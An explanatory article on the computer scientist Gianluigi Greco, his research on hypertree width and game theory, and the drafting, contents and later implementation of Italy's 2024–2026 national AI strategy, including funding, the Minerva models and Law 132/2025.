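# Gianluigi Greco and the making of Italy's national AI strategy

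## Who Gianluigi Greco is and how the strategy came to be written

Gianluigi Greco is an Italian computer scientist and a professor at the University of Calabria, where he has been rector since October 2025. He coordinated the committee of experts (the 2023 committee) that wrote Italy's national strategy on artificial intelligence for 2024–2026, and he now coordinates the committee (the 2026 committee) preparing the update for 2026–2028. In a strategy of this kind, the experts set out what they think the country should fund, build and teach. It is not a law, and the government can choose whether to act on it.

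Both committees answer to Alessio Butti, the undersecretary in charge of technological innovation at the prime minister's office. Butti signed the decree of 6 May 2026 that made Greco coordinator for the second time (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026). Greco also leads the digital technology body of CRUI, the Italian rectors' conference. Laura Ramaciotti, the conference's president, appointed him in November 2025, as Prima Pagina News reported in *Crui & Intelligenza Artificiale. I rettori italiani scelgono Gianluigi Greco* (2025). The group works out shared ways for universities to use new technology and helps them reach agreements with large suppliers. In October 2026, Zazoom's *Greco Crui* (2026) still listed him as coordinator of CRUI's ICT commission.

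### Career and the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence

Greco has spent most of his working life in Calabria, one of Italy's poorer regions. In a November 2026 interview with CalabriaNews24, *Gianluigi Greco, il rettore dell'Unical si racconta*, he recalled that as a young researcher at Oxford he had the chance to stay, thought about it for a long time and went home, although that seemed the harder choice. He was a research associate at the National Research Council (CNR) in 2007–2008 and an invited professor at Paris-Dauphine in 2014. In 2018 he became head of the University of Calabria's department of mathematics and computer science.

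Greco had some experience of AI in government before the 2023 committee existed. According to SFSCON's speaker biography, *Gianluigi Greco*, he was in the working group that defined an AI platform for primary health care at AGENAS, the national agency for regional health services. He also sat on the ethics committee of PRODIGIT, a finance ministry project that develops tools for tax judges. The committee later cited both projects as examples of AI already under way in the Italian state.

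Greco was president of the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence (AIxIA) from January 2022 to the end of 2025. Researchers and professors founded AIxIA in 1988 as a non-profit scientific society, and it has more than 1,500 members from universities and research centres. It holds an annual conference, publishes the journal *Intelligenza Artificiale*, runs working groups on subjects from robotics to language processing, and gives prizes and grants to young researchers. During Greco's presidency it also organised the 2025 European AI conference, ECAI, and compiled a survey of AI teaching in Italy with a national university laboratory. The 2023 committee used that survey for its count of more than 160 degree programmes at 53 universities. AIxIA (2026) announced in January that its new board had elected Andrea Orlandini, a robotics and planning researcher at CNR, to succeed Greco.

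### His research

Greco works on the theoretical side of AI and databases. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Italy Joint Advisory Group on Artificial Intelligence* lists his fields as knowledge representation and reasoning, coordination among many agents, and algorithms that take fairness into account. In much of this work, he looks for conditions that make a hard problem easy.

Take a database query that combines several tables, or a constraint problem such as drawing up a timetable. Mathematically these are the same task: find values for a set of variables so that every table, or every constraint, accepts them at once. The general problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast on every case. But if the tables hang together like the branches of a tree, a program can start at the leaves and work inwards, discarding rows that have no partner in the next table,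 and it never has to build a huge intermediate result. Georg Gottlob, Nicola Leone and Francesco Scarcello introduced hypertree width around 1999 to measure how far a query is from this ideal. (Leone was Greco's predecessor as rector.)

The smallest interesting example has three tables, R(a,b), S(b,c) and T(c,a). The query returns all triples (a,b,c) such that (a,b) is a row of R, (b,c) is a row of S and (c,a) is a row of T. If each table records who follows whom on a social network, the answers are triples in which a follows b, b follows c and c follows a.

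- **Why it is cyclic.** A table is a leaf if some single other table contains all the variables it shares with the rest. R shares *a* with T and *b* with S, and neither of those tables contains both. The same goes for S and T, so there is no leaf to start from.
- **Why its width is 2.** Tree-shaped queries have width 1, so this one needs at least 2. Two tables are enough: join R and S on *b*, which gives a list of triples (a,b,c), and then strike out every triple whose pair (c,a) is missing from T.
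- **What it costs.** With *n* rows in each table, the joined list has at most *n*² rows.

In general, the width is the largest number of tables one has to join at any point of the best possible tree. If the width is a fixed number *k*, the work grows roughly as *n* to the power *k*, however many tables there are. A ring of ten tables still has width 2, so checking whether it has any answer takes on the order of *n*² steps, whereas brute force has *n*¹⁰ combinations of rows to try.

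Greco joined this line of research after hypertree width had been introduced. With Scarcello and Leone he added weights to the trees, so that a database system can pick the tree of small width that needs the least computation for the data it holds. With Scarcello he studied tree projections, a more general framework in which the building blocks can be any tables already available. They showed that such a decomposition exists exactly when one side can win a certain pursuit game on the query's structure. This result also gave researchers a description they had lacked for a close relative of hypertree width.

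He applied the same idea to games. In a 2005 paper that won the IJCAI-JAIR prize in 2008, Gottlob, Greco and Scarcello studied pure Nash equilibria, outcomes in which no player gains by changing only their own strategy. Deciding whether a game has one is NP-hard even under tight restrictions, but it becomes tractable if each player depends on few others and the pattern of dependence has small hypertree width.

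In a coalition game, players earn money in groups and must divide it. A division belongs to the *core* if no group could earn more by leaving. The core can be empty. Suppose that three players earn 100 together, but any two of them could also earn 100 without the third. Each pair must then receive at least 100, and since the three pairs count each player twice, the players need at least 150 in all. The number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of players, so Greco, Enrico Malizia, Luigi Palopoli and Scarcello (2011) asked how hard it is to check whether a division belongs to the core when the game has a short description, such as a network whose links carry values. A single group that would earn more by leaving is enough to prove that a division lies outside the core. They also studied the *bargaining set*, which lets players answer each objection to a division with a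 counter-objection, and proved that checking a division against it belongs to a class of problems believed to be harder.

A third strand of Greco's research concerns how opinions spread through networks. His 2018 prize paper with Vincenzo Auletta and Diodato Ferraioli models people who hold one of two opinions and switch to the majority opinion among their neighbours. They proved that on any network, some group made up of half the people can convert everyone else to its opinion. Whether a minority can do so depends on features of the network that are NP-hard to identify.

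### The programme that the committee replaced

Italy already had two AI strategies when Greco's committee first met. The sociologists d'Albergo and Giovanelli, in *Politiche dell'intelligenza artificiale* (2025), trace both to a 2018 European Commission plan that invited every member state to adopt one. The first, from 2020, had a target of €2.5 billion of investment over five years, but the only fund set aside for AI and related technologies held €45 million, and the government suspended it in 2022.

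Nine months after taking office, Mario Draghi's government brought in a successor strategy, the *National Strategic Programme on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), with the help of nine experts. It covered 2022–2024 and had six objectives, eleven priority sectors and 24 policies in three areas (talent and skills, research, and applications). Most of the money was to come from the PNRR, Italy's EU-funded recovery plan. By d'Albergo and Giovanelli's count, the government named possible funding for 16 of the policies. Of these, 14 relied on the PNRR, and 11 relied on it alone.

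Under the programme, new doctoral scholarships in AI rose from 156 in 2022 to 342 in 2023, and the recovery money paid for FAIR, a partnership of universities, research bodies and companies that does basic research on AI. The programme's measures to attract researchers from abroad failed.

d'Albergo and Giovanelli give several reasons why it was nevertheless short-lived. It was tied to the recovery plan's short deadlines, and it had no procedure for later evaluation and updating. Then, in the autumn of 2022, two things happened within weeks of each other: Giorgia Meloni's right-wing government took office, and OpenAI launched ChatGPT. The change of government was probably enough by itself to produce a new document, since Draghi's had also replaced its predecessor's. But there was support for a revision outside the governing parties too. The regional governments had backed one, as the Conferenza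 delle Regioni e delle Province autonome (2023) recorded, because they wanted Italy to keep pace with the large sums that other countries were investing.

### The 2023 committee at work

On 6 July 2023, the ministers on the interministerial committee for the digital transition formally agreed to revise the 2022–2024 programme. A decree of 13 October set up the expert committee to directly support Butti, who presented it to the press in Rome on 9 November. The expert committee's task was to analyse the impact of AI and draw up a plan to guide its development responsibly and inclusively, according to *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023) by the Agency for Digital Italy (AgID), the government body that supported the work.

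The committee had thirteen members at that point and fourteen by the time it published. They came from these fields:

| Field | Members |
|---|---|
| Computer science and engineering | Gianluigi Greco, Guido Boella, Virginio Cantoni, Rita Cucchiara |
| Bioengineering and robotics | Maria Chiara Carrozza (then president of CNR), Silvestro Micera |
| Astrophysics | Viviana Acquaviva |
| Management and business strategy | Agostino La Bella, Giuliano Noci |
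| Law, financial crime and security | Edoardo Carlo Raffiotta, Ranieri Razzante, Antonio Teti (the late addition) |
| Theology and ethics | Paolo Benanti, adviser to Pope Francis on AI |
| Science communication | Marco Camisani Calzolari |

d'Albergo and Giovanelli write that the government replaced every one of Draghi's nine experts, which they call a predictable form of spoils system, and that the new group was more mixed than the old one, which had consisted of academics from Italian public research. It was more mixed by discipline, certainly. By profession the change was smaller: of the thirteen people whom AgID presented in November, all but Camisani Calzolari held a university or research post.

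Benanti's name causes some confusion because he also chaired a second commission, on AI and information. It dealt with journalism and publishing and belonged to the department for information and publishing in the prime minister's office. Its first chairman was Giuliano Amato, a former prime minister and former president of the Constitutional Court. Meloni publicly distanced herself from his appointment, and Benanti replaced him when he left in January 2024. Greco's committee, which had a separate mandate, wrote the national strategy.

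It is hard to tell how much of the text the fourteen members drafted themselves. They had a technical secretariat at AgID, with nineteen people under Simone Guanziroli. Under AgID's *Determinazione direttoriale* of 7 November 2023, the secretariat's staff took the minutes, wrote summary notes for Butti, and were to prepare the final document on the committee's work by 31 January 2024. They could also speak at meetings and propose initiatives. Nobody on the secretariat received a fee or expenses.

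A ten-point summary of the strategy came out in April 2024. The full text followed on 22 July, almost six months after the deadline and ten days after the EU published its AI Act. The Senate was then starting hearings on a national AI bill, and AgID's *Pubblicato il documento completo della Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale 2024-2026* (2024) presented the strategy as a way to help the government prepare the bill. In AgID's English version (2024), Greco said the strategy "frames artificial intelligence as a concrete driver of development for our country".

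In its 2026 decree, the Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri stated that the strategy had been updated after the AI Act's approval. If so, the revision was not thorough, because in the published chapter on risks the committee still wrote about the act in the future tense and referred readers to the Commission's 2021 proposal.

### What changed between the two documents

In 2022 the Draghi government described Italy as strong in AI research but weak in using it, with about 12% of Europe's GDP but only about 3% of its AI market. Greco's committee gave much the same diagnosis two years later in AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026*. It ranked Italy seventh in the world for AI publications and reported that just 15% of small and medium-sized firms had started an AI pilot project in 2022.

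The old programme had three areas. Two were about people and research, and the third covered everything to do with companies and public offices. The committee gave research, public administration, business and training an area each. It then added two layers that cut across all four, one for infrastructure and one for carrying out, coordinating and monitoring the plan. It also replaced the list of eleven sectors with fields of application grouped by purpose. Manufacturing, the digital industry and finance were listed under competitiveness, while health, education, the protection of the country's heritage and environment, and privacy and security were listed under people's well-being. Public administration came under both.

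Generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content, accounts for much of the difference in outlook. The committee listed it, along with new law and a greater concern for ethics, among the reasons the 2021 document had gone out of date, and noted that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months. Such systems are built on foundation models, which are large models, trained on broad data, that developers can adapt to many tasks. Foreign companies make most of these models. The committee worried that a country that only buys such systems becomes dependent on suppliers whose guarantees may be inadequate, and imports the values and ideas built into the systems, a danger it called cultural homogenisation.

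The old programme had started from the principle that "Italy's AI is a European AI", and it sought strategic autonomy for Europe. The committee kept the European framework and its human-centred principles, but it wanted Italy to build its own technology, at least in some specialised fields. d'Albergo and Giovanelli read this as an attempt to bring AI policy into line with the government's sovereigntist politics. They point to the chapter on risks, which deals with dangers to Italy in particular and has no counterpart in the earlier strategies. The committee's argument does match the government's language, as Butti was warning about dependence on foreign suppliers in March 2024. But it also has a technical basis, because by 2024 a few general-purpose models had become the foundation for many more products than in 2021. The April summary, AgID's *Strategia Italiana per l'Intelligenza Artificiale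 2024-2026* (2024), already proposed three national foundation models that would handle more than one kind of data and comply with European values and rules.

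## What the 2024–2026 strategy proposes and how its parts are meant to work

In the full text, the committee gave an economic reason for building such models in Italy. Much of Italian industry consists of small and medium-sized manufacturers whose advantage is their knowledge of their craft, and the committee feared they would lose that advantage if they relied on AI developed abroad. It wanted Italian researchers and software companies to build systems from a "country-specific" perspective, with Italian data. It also wanted Italian research groups to connect with the large international platforms, so the plan did not mean isolation, as Il Sole 24 Ore noted in *Italian strategy for artificial intelligence*.

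Under the strategy, companies and public offices, which needed results quickly, could start with products already available in Italy, while researchers worked on harder problems over the medium to long term.

The committee gave no example of a firm that had lost its competitive advantage because of imported software, and did not estimate how often this might happen. It also did not consider whether a manufacturer could keep its advantage by adapting a foreign model with its own data. Its argument is therefore stronger on why Italian firms should keep and organise their data than on why the underlying model has to be Italian.

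### The six risks

The committee chose not to draw up a general framework of AI risks. Such a framework would look the same in any country, it reasoned, and the EU was already setting the limits by law. It did write that badly managed AI could widen social inequality and even endanger democracy. But the six risks in AgID's *Italian Strategy for Artificial Intelligence 2024-2026*, the English edition, are risks of carrying out this particular strategy in Italy:

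- *Non-action.* The committee called Italy historically resistant to information technology and thought that timid steps would waste money. It also counted buying foreign systems and merely building interfaces on top of them as a form of non-action, so a country could spend heavily on AI and still be doing nothing in this sense.
- *Cultural homogenisation.* To guard against imported values, the committee wanted the models that public offices use to respect Italy's constitutional values.
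- *National over-regulation.* EU rules on data, privacy and digital services were already piling up, and the AI Act was on its way. Italy should help people apply the act with guidelines, and should not build more law on top of it.
- *Work.* The committee thought catastrophic forecasts about employment were probably unreliable and expected new occupations to replace old ones. It accepted that its own strategy would speed up the change, and relied on retraining to soften it.
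- *Digital divide.* Skills and technology vary a great deal between Italian regions. Spending on talent and courses could make this worse, so the committee preferred national programmes to scattered local projects.
- *Ineffectiveness.* The plan could fail, or go out of date while officials were still carrying it out. The committee's remedy was a system of coordination and monitoring, with an indicator and a target for every action.

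Three of these (non-action, over-regulation and ineffectiveness) are ways in which Italy might get too little out of AI. None is about people misusing powerful models or losing control of them. Technical safety comes up briefly elsewhere. The committee suggested research on making AI robust in safety-critical settings, reliability checks for systems in public offices, and software that detects cyberattacks early. The English edition omits the paragraph on robustness, which appears in AgID's Italian edition.

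The warning about over-regulation fits poorly with the last chapter, where the committee proposed a new national agency to supervise compliance with the AI Act and check the bodies that certify high-risk systems. The agency would work closely with ACN, the national cybersecurity agency, but remain independent of it. The committee argued that the privacy, competition, communications and financial authorities already had overlapping powers, and that companies needed one expert office to guide them. Such an office could well save companies time, but the committee did not explain how it would settle disagreements among the older authorities.

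### Twenty-seven actions and one foundation

The plan itself consists of 27 actions. Three of them are "enabling" actions, on which the other 24 depend.

| Area | Actions | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Enabling | 3 | A register of datasets and models; communication networks; the AI Foundation |
| Research | 6 | FAIR; hiring; Italian foundation models; interdisciplinary projects; a competition for long-shot ideas; joint research with other countries |
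| Public administration | 6 | Guidelines on adopting, buying and building AI; services for citizens; internal procedures; staff training |
| Enterprises | 5 | Facilitators for small firms; finance; joint laboratories; start-ups; help with certification and EU rules |
| Training | 7 | Schools; placements and exchanges; AI teaching in all degree courses; the national PhD; retraining; public information; technical institutes |

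The AI Foundation would carry out the strategy, run the register, control the facilitators and coordinate the evaluation of funding applications from small firms and start-ups. It would also publish a yearly forecast of how companies and public offices would use AI. The committee wanted to give the foundation a fund, which income from the actions could later top up, but did not say how large it should be. The foundation would be under the direct control of the prime minister's office.

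The register (action A.1) is the most original of the enabling actions. Anyone who received public money for an AI project would have to enter the datasets they used and the models they produced. Guidelines would set who could see each entry and on what terms they could reuse it. The committee hoped that a town could adopt a system another town had already paid for, and that a company could train its software on data about Italian products. Public offices would also catalogue their existing databases and label each one by quality and confidentiality.

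On copyright, the committee proposed that publicly funded researchers should have the greatest possible freedom to use content and data for models that they release as open source. If somebody uses material in the register for profit, however, the committee said that the rights holders should receive fair compensation. It did not say who would set the price, or what would happen if a company built a commercial product on one of the open models.

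Action A.2 is about networks. The committee expected AI to increase data traffic enough to congest the internet, especially in busy areas. It proposed networks that adjust to demand, incentives for operators, and techniques such as compressing data or processing it close to where people use it.

There is no action for computing power, even though the committee wrote in the same chapter that AI depends heavily on large computing resources, that Italy must keep investing in them, and that data had become equally indispensable infrastructure. Its actions cover only data and networks, and it neither planned a new supercomputer nor assigned time on an existing one. The omission matters most for the Italian foundation models, because training one takes a great many specialised chips for weeks or months.

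### Researchers and Italian models

The research actions start from the problem that the PNRR had funded FAIR and many new research posts for only a few years. FAIR had more than 350 researchers in ten hubs and either 13 or 15 founding universities (both figures appear in the text). Through a national computing consortium, it reached more than 50 research centres.

In action R.1, the committee asked for more investment in FAIR and an extension of the partnership. It wanted to bring in more companies, both those that develop AI and those that could use it, and possibly to set up regional or thematic branches. FAIR would also do commissioned research for public offices and test AI products for them on technical, legal and ethical grounds. The committee asked for an analysis of FAIR's problems and was open to redesigning the organisation.

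Action R.2 is a special plan for hiring researchers. Many of the researchers the PNRR paid for had fixed-term contracts, and the committee predicted that universities could not keep them on their normal budgets, so Italy would lose people it had just trained. The committee proposed opening tenure-track posts and professorships, and equivalent positions in research institutes, for the best of them. It also proposed incentives for companies to hire the others and for researchers abroad to come to Italy. The reasoning is sound, but the committee did not say how many posts it wanted.

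For comparison, the committee cited Germany, which it said had set aside €500 million in 2024 alone for 150 new AI professorships. On the next page, it described the same sum as Germany's investment in foundation models. Neither description matches what Germany had announced. According to Science|Business' *Germany promises huge boost in artificial intelligence research funding and European coordination* (2023), the research ministry planned to spend nearly €500 million on AI in total in 2024, including on supercomputing, skills and research groups led by women as well as the 150 chairs. If all the money had gone to the chairs, each would have cost more than €3 million in a single year. A Bundestag paper puts the minister's promised investment at €1.6 billion over the parliamentary term. Because the committee named no sum for Italy, readers could not tell how large the gap between the two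 countries was.

Under Action R.3, the committee wanted Italy to design both large language models and large multimodal models, which handle images or sound as well as text. Both kinds were to be based on Italian and able to work in other languages. The action's Italian title is *Progettazione di LMM italiani*, where LMM stands for large multimodal model. The title has confused readers of the English edition, where it appears as "Design of Italian Large Molecule Models" and, elsewhere, as "Large Molecule Manufacturers". The description in the Italian edition also mistakenly swaps the abbreviations for the two kinds of model.

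It admitted that private laboratories were investing sums often out of scale for Italy. Its way round this was to specialise. Research teams, possibly with private partners, would compete for money to build models for particular fields such as health or public administration. The programme could run in phases, with a monitoring body deciding after each one which projects should continue. Every model would have to meet six conditions:

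1. The developers disclose their training data, so that others can check compliance with the law on privacy, discrimination and human rights.
2. The model has protection against hallucinations, meaning false content that it generates.
3. The developers protect the rights of authors whose works are in the training data.
4. People can trace content that the model has generated, for example through a watermark, a hidden statistical mark in the output.
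5. The developers limit the environmental cost, in particular by finding ways to make models smaller.
6. Somebody assesses the social and economic effects over the medium and long term.

An ethics committee would also have to approve each project's general outline and methods, point out its risks and steer its design towards safe and reliable choices.

Some of these conditions are fairly easy for an outsider to check, such as whether a team has published a list of its data sources or added a watermark. The condition about hallucinations is harder to check. Nobody knew in 2024 how to stop a language model from ever producing falsehoods, so the condition needs an acceptable error rate, and the committee did not set one. It also did not say who would do the assessment in the sixth condition, or whether a bad result could stop a project.

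### How a small firm would use the system

Few small firms had tried AI, so in action I.1 the committee proposed a network of local "facilitators", each responsible for one or more supply chains. Facilitators would connect Italian software companies with the firms that need software.

Take furniture, one of the industries that the committee named. Suppose that twenty small workshops all lose money on wooden boards with hidden flaws.

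1. The furniture facilitator assesses how far each workshop has gone with digital technology and finds that all twenty have the same problem.
2. It brings in an Italian software company, which builds one tool for the whole supply chain: a camera photographs each board and a model marks the likely flaws. A workshop that uses unusual woods can order its own version.
3. The workshops apply together for money under action I.2, which combines ordinary finance, venture capital, possible private equity and vouchers that a firm can spend on the facilitator's services.
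4. The facilitator collects the photographs, along with the woodworkers' judgements about them, and enters these in the national register. The software company enters the trained model, because public money helped to pay for it.
5. A second company finds the data in the register and uses them to build a tool for makers of wooden floors.

The plan depends on the fourth step. The committee wanted to protect the kind of knowledge that an experienced woodworker uses to assess a board, and a workshop may not want its competitors to have it. The committee suggested techniques that let people analyse data without seeing the confidential parts, and synthetic data, which imitate the patterns in real records without copying them. It also wanted training to build trust in data sharing. These measures might be enough for photographs of boards, but they are less likely to persuade a firm whose data reveal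 its costs or designs. The guidelines on access, which would decide the matter, did not exist yet.

Besides the work in the example, facilitators would also certify firms' digital skills, promote training, connect small suppliers with large companies and support start-ups. A facilitator could tell a firm that it needs AI, receive the firm's voucher for helping, and then certify the result. The committee set no rule against this. It also left unclear how facilitators would differ from the eight competence centres and the 40 European Digital Innovation Hubs that Italy was already funding. The hubs offered cheap digital services to the same small firms.

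Action I.3 would set up joint laboratories for companies ready to do research, with industry and universities contributing equally. Action I.5 would help software companies pay for certification and encourage small firms and start-ups to use regulatory sandboxes, where they can try out a product under controlled conditions.

In Action I.4, the committee proposed funding and tax relief for start-ups, along with university laboratories on a British model, where researchers work with business people to turn an idea into a company. It reported that Italy had 0.68 AI start-ups per million inhabitants, against 2.05 in France and 1.99 in Germany. The Italian figure is hard to interpret. In a country of about 59 million people it comes to about 40 companies, yet in an earlier chapter the committee counted just over 350 AI start-ups founded since 2017. The figure may be a yearly rate, but the committee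 gave neither a definition nor a source.

### Training and public offices

The national PhD in AI began in the 2020/2021 academic year. It is a federation of five doctorates involving 61 universities and research bodies, and about 150 students joined in each of the first three intakes. The ministry had paid for the first two intakes and the PNRR for most of the third, so this programme's funding was also about to run out. In action F.4, the committee asked for joint funding of at least 40 scholarships a year for each doctorate, or 200 in total, a third more than in the earlier intakes. It also wanted a steady budget for shared courses, because they had been funded only in the programme's first two years.

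Action F.5, the retraining programme, has separate courses for workers who use AI, for technicians, and for managers, who may have to reorganise their departments around it. Much of the teaching would happen in supply-chain academies, a model some regions had already tried. In these academies, larger companies, trade associations and training bodies form a consortium and teach the employees of the small firms in the chain as well as their own. In the furniture example, the people who used to inspect the boards would learn to work with the camera at one of these academies.

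The committee argued for retraining on the grounds that AI might reduce employment because workers lack the skills for the new jobs, not because machines take over the old ones. It was more confident here than in its chapter on risks, where it wrote that there was no consensus among studies on how AI affects work. If automation removes more jobs than it creates, courses will help some workers but will not make up for the shortfall in jobs, and the committee proposed no action for that case.

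The strategy proposed some AI teaching in every university degree course, including those outside science and technology. The state would reward universities according to the share of their courses that included it. In schools, teachers would receive training before pupils did.

In public administration, the committee wanted to stop thousands of offices from buying incompatible systems. National guidelines would sort AI applications into classes and set minimum standards for each, so that citizens would get much the same service from any local authority. Larger projects would start as pilots and then spread across the country. The committee suggested software to fill in forms for citizens and to check officials' draft decisions against the law and recommend changes. It also asked for a department of AI at the National School of Administration and for well-paid specialists with specific responsibilities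 in each administration, though the English edition omits the request for specialists.

The committee wanted public offices to favour platforms developed in Italy when building their own systems. It also wanted citizens to be able to use public services without being required to use proprietary apps. These aims are separate because an Italian company can lock in its customers as effectively as a foreign one.

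### How the committee planned to measure results

The AI Foundation would publish an annual report on each of the four areas, tracking progress with key performance indicators (KPIs) and "flagship projects", a few visible projects whose progress is meant to indicate how a whole sector is doing. The committee compared these projects to the American space programme, whose results people long took as a sign of the state of American science in general.

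The KPIs for training are the number of degree courses outside computing that teach AI, the number of new doctoral students, and a survey of what the public knows about AI. The KPIs for research are publication data and a review of FAIR and the Italian models. For business, the foundation would use the national statistics office's survey of AI adoption and count start-ups and AI developers. The committee thought a single measure for the whole public sector would cost too much, so it relied on two flagship projects instead. Citizens would rate the new services, and experts would judge whether internal procedures had become more efficient.

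A panel of experts would interpret all this by the Delphi method, which the RAND Corporation developed during the Cold War. Each expert answers a questionnaire anonymously, which makes it easier to disagree with a famous colleague. A facilitator then sends everyone a summary of the answers and the reasons behind them, and the experts can revise their answers. After several rounds their views usually move closer together, although they can also agree on something false. The foundation that convenes the panel would also have spent the money and carried out the actions.

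The strategy's main defect is its missing targets. The committee wrote in the monitoring chapter that the document had already given each action in the four areas a target value and a quantitative indicator, but neither language version does so. The only figure in the 24 actions that could serve as a target is the 40 scholarships for each doctorate. AgID's April summary had included a few more, namely the three foundation models, at least three large national projects in public administration, and funding for at least three further intakes of the PhD. The July text omits all of these. The omission matters because the committee was relying on targets to guard against the risk of ineffectiveness.

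Some of the monitoring chapter's cross-references are also wrong. It lists citizens' services as action PA.5, internal efficiency as PA.6 and the facilitators as I.2, but in the list of actions these are PA.4, PA.5 and I.1. Perhaps the committee wrote the chapter for an earlier draft with different numbering, and the targets disappeared in the same revision.

Even with targets, some of the KPIs would be hard to interpret. The share of small and medium-sized firms with an AI pilot had risen from 6% to 15% in one year, before the strategy existed. If it kept rising, the foundation could not tell from the survey alone how much the facilitators had contributed. It would have to compare firms that had used a facilitator with similar firms that had not, and the committee did not ask for that comparison.

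The committee deliberately left out costs. It said that comparing results with spending, or with what else the same money might have achieved, would require value judgements outside the strategy's scope. It considered measuring effectiveness alone a step forward for Italian public policy. The foundation could therefore report that the PhD had filled all 200 places and that the facilitators had reached a thousand firms, but the government would still not know which of the two should get more money.

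## What became of the strategy in money, law and institutions

The strategy came without a budget, and the law that followed it brought almost no new money. Italy pays for AI through separate programmes, many of which relied on EU recovery funds, according to the OECD's *Progress in Implementing the European Union Coordinated Plan on Artificial Intelligence*, a country note based on a survey and interviews from 2024.

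The largest sums in the note are for programmes that are only partly about AI. Transition 5.0, a €6.3 billion plan, set aside €4.41 billion for digital projects. Its incentives included tax credits for companies that invested in 2024 or 2025 and cut their energy consumption. Robots and cloud services also qualified, so the total is a poor measure of how much Italian firms spent on AI. The eight competence centres, whose work overlaps with that of the proposed facilitators, had €113.4 million through 2025.

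### The billion-euro fund

In March 2024 Giorgia Meloni announced €1 billion of investment in AI through CDP Venture Capital, a fund manager controlled by the state lender Cassa Depositi e Prestiti. The sum was later written into Article 23 of Law 132/2025, Italy's national AI law. Under that article, public money can buy stakes in innovative small and medium-sized firms and in larger companies that might become national champions.

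The law draws on a venture capital support fund that an earlier government created in the budget for 2019, so the billion was not new money. It is also a maximum, and AI companies share it with firms in cybersecurity, quantum computing and telecommunications.

Because the fund buys shares, it can help only companies. That suits the strategy's actions on finance and start-ups, but an equity fund cannot pay for a professorship, a doctoral scholarship or a public register of datasets. The law provides no money for these either. Its one new appropriation is €300,000 a year in 2025 and 2026 for AI projects at the foreign ministry, and a financial clause rules out any other new cost to the public budget. The OECD also attributed about €800 million to the bill, "in collaboration with various agencies", but gave no breakdown, and that figure is hard to reconcile with the clause.

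### FAIR, Italian models and computing

FAIR, the research partnership that the 2023 committee wanted to extend, received €114.5 million from the recovery plan. The OECD counted more than 400 senior and 380 junior researchers in FAIR's activities, at 14 universities (the strategy gives both 13 and 15), four national research institutes and several companies. Through calls for proposals, the partnership also brought in 53 other universities and 86 mostly small companies.

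If FAIR spent its grant evenly over three years, it used about €38 million a year. Countries had to meet their recovery plan targets by the end of August 2026, so keeping the partnership at that size would require a similar annual sum from the ordinary budget. Junior researchers are the most exposed to a loss of funding, as the committee had foreseen, and Law 132/2025 did not solve the problem.

FAIR helped to produce an Italian language model. Roberto Navigli's group at Sapienza University in Rome trained the Minerva models on Leonardo, the supercomputer at the Cineca research centre in Bologna. The largest, released in November 2024, has seven billion parameters and was trained on almost 2.5 trillion tokens (pieces of words), about as many in Italian as in English. Its weights are open, so anyone can download and run it, and the group disclosed its data sources, which was the first of the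 committee's six conditions. But the first Minerva models came out in April 2024, three months before the full strategy, so they are evidence that the earlier investment in FAIR worked and cannot count as a result of action R.3.

Almawave, an Italian software company, also used Leonardo to train its Velvet models, which it released in January 2025. Both families are small by international standards. Training computation grows roughly with the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of text, so a model ten times as large, trained on ten times as much text, needs about a hundred times the computation. Academic groups that share a national machine with climate scientists and drug researchers cannot easily get that much more computing time.

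Italy has made some of its most visible investments in computing, although the strategy had no action for it. The Leonardo supercomputer opened in 2022 and ranked ninth in the world in November 2024. EuroHPC, the EU's joint supercomputing body, is putting €28 million into an upgrade called LISA, which adds a section designed for AI. In December 2024, EuroHPC chose Bologna as the site of one of its first "AI factories", centres that combine a supercomputer for AI with support for researchers and companies. The EU and Italian bodies plan to invest a total of about €430 million in the project, called IT4LIA.

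Computing power in Italy can support foreign models as well as Italian ones. According to the OECD, the Leonardo supercomputer contributed to the development of Mistral 7B, a widely used open model from a French company. That is good for Europe, and it fits the Draghi government's idea of European autonomy better than the 2023 committee's case for national models.

The government is also encouraging private data centres. On 4 August 2026 it declared two projects, together worth about €6.8 billion, to be of strategic national interest, according to *Consiglio dei Ministri n. 185 del 4 agosto 2026* (2026) by the builders' association ANCE. One is a campus of up to 400 megawatts near Milan. The other, of up to 30 megawatts, would occupy a former coal mine in Sardinia and have its own renewable energy. These are investment plans, and Italian researchers will benefit only if the owners sell or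 give them computing time.

### AI in companies, public offices and schools

The best figures on companies' use of AI come from Istat, the national statistics office, which every year surveys a sample of firms with at least ten employees. It asks whether they use any of several technologies, such as software that analyses text, recognises images or generates language. Statistics offices across the EU ask the same questions, so the results can be compared between countries.

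| Year | Italian firms using AI | EU average |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 2024 | 8.2% | 13.5% |
| 2025 | 16.4% | 20.0% |

The share of Italian firms using AI doubled in a year. In 2025 a little over half of large firms used it, against about 16% of small and medium-sized ones, so the gap that worried the committee remains. A company counts as a user whether it has rebuilt its production line around AI or only pays for a writing assistant.

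AI use grew quickly across the EU as generative AI became cheap and easy to try, so the strategy should not be credited with the increase in Italy. The figures are also not comparable with the 15% of small firms that the committee reported for 2022, because that number referred to pilot projects. Istat's measure put use among all firms at about 5% in 2023.

In public administration, AgID started on the guidelines the committee had asked for, and in February 2025 it put a draft on adopting AI out for consultation. In the 2024/25 school year, the education ministry began piloting AI assistants in 15 schools in Calabria, Lazio, Lombardy and Tuscany. The OECD describes the pilot as part of the strategy. A pilot of this size can reveal problems with a tool, but it is far too small to narrow the skills gap between regions.

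### What Law 132/2025 changed

Until 2025, an Italian government could replace its predecessor's AI strategy or drop it without writing another. Law 132/2025 made the strategy a legal duty. The Gazzetta Ufficiale published the law, *Disposizioni e deleghe al Governo in materia di intelligenza artificiale*, on 25 September 2025, and it took effect on 10 October.

Under Article 19, the prime minister's office prepares the strategy in agreement with the two national AI authorities, AgID and ACN. It must also consult the enterprise minister on industrial policy and incentives, the university minister on higher education and research, and the defence minister on systems with both civilian and military uses, but it does not need their agreement. The interministerial committee for the digital transition then approves the strategy, at least every two years.

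Under the same article, the prime minister's office coordinates and monitors the strategy's implementation through AgID, with ACN involved in its own field, and sends the results to Parliament every year. The OECD's account of how Italy carries out the strategy similarly lists the prime minister's department for digital transformation, AgID and ACN as the responsible bodies. The committee had wanted the AI Foundation to do this work, but the foundation has no role in either arrangement.

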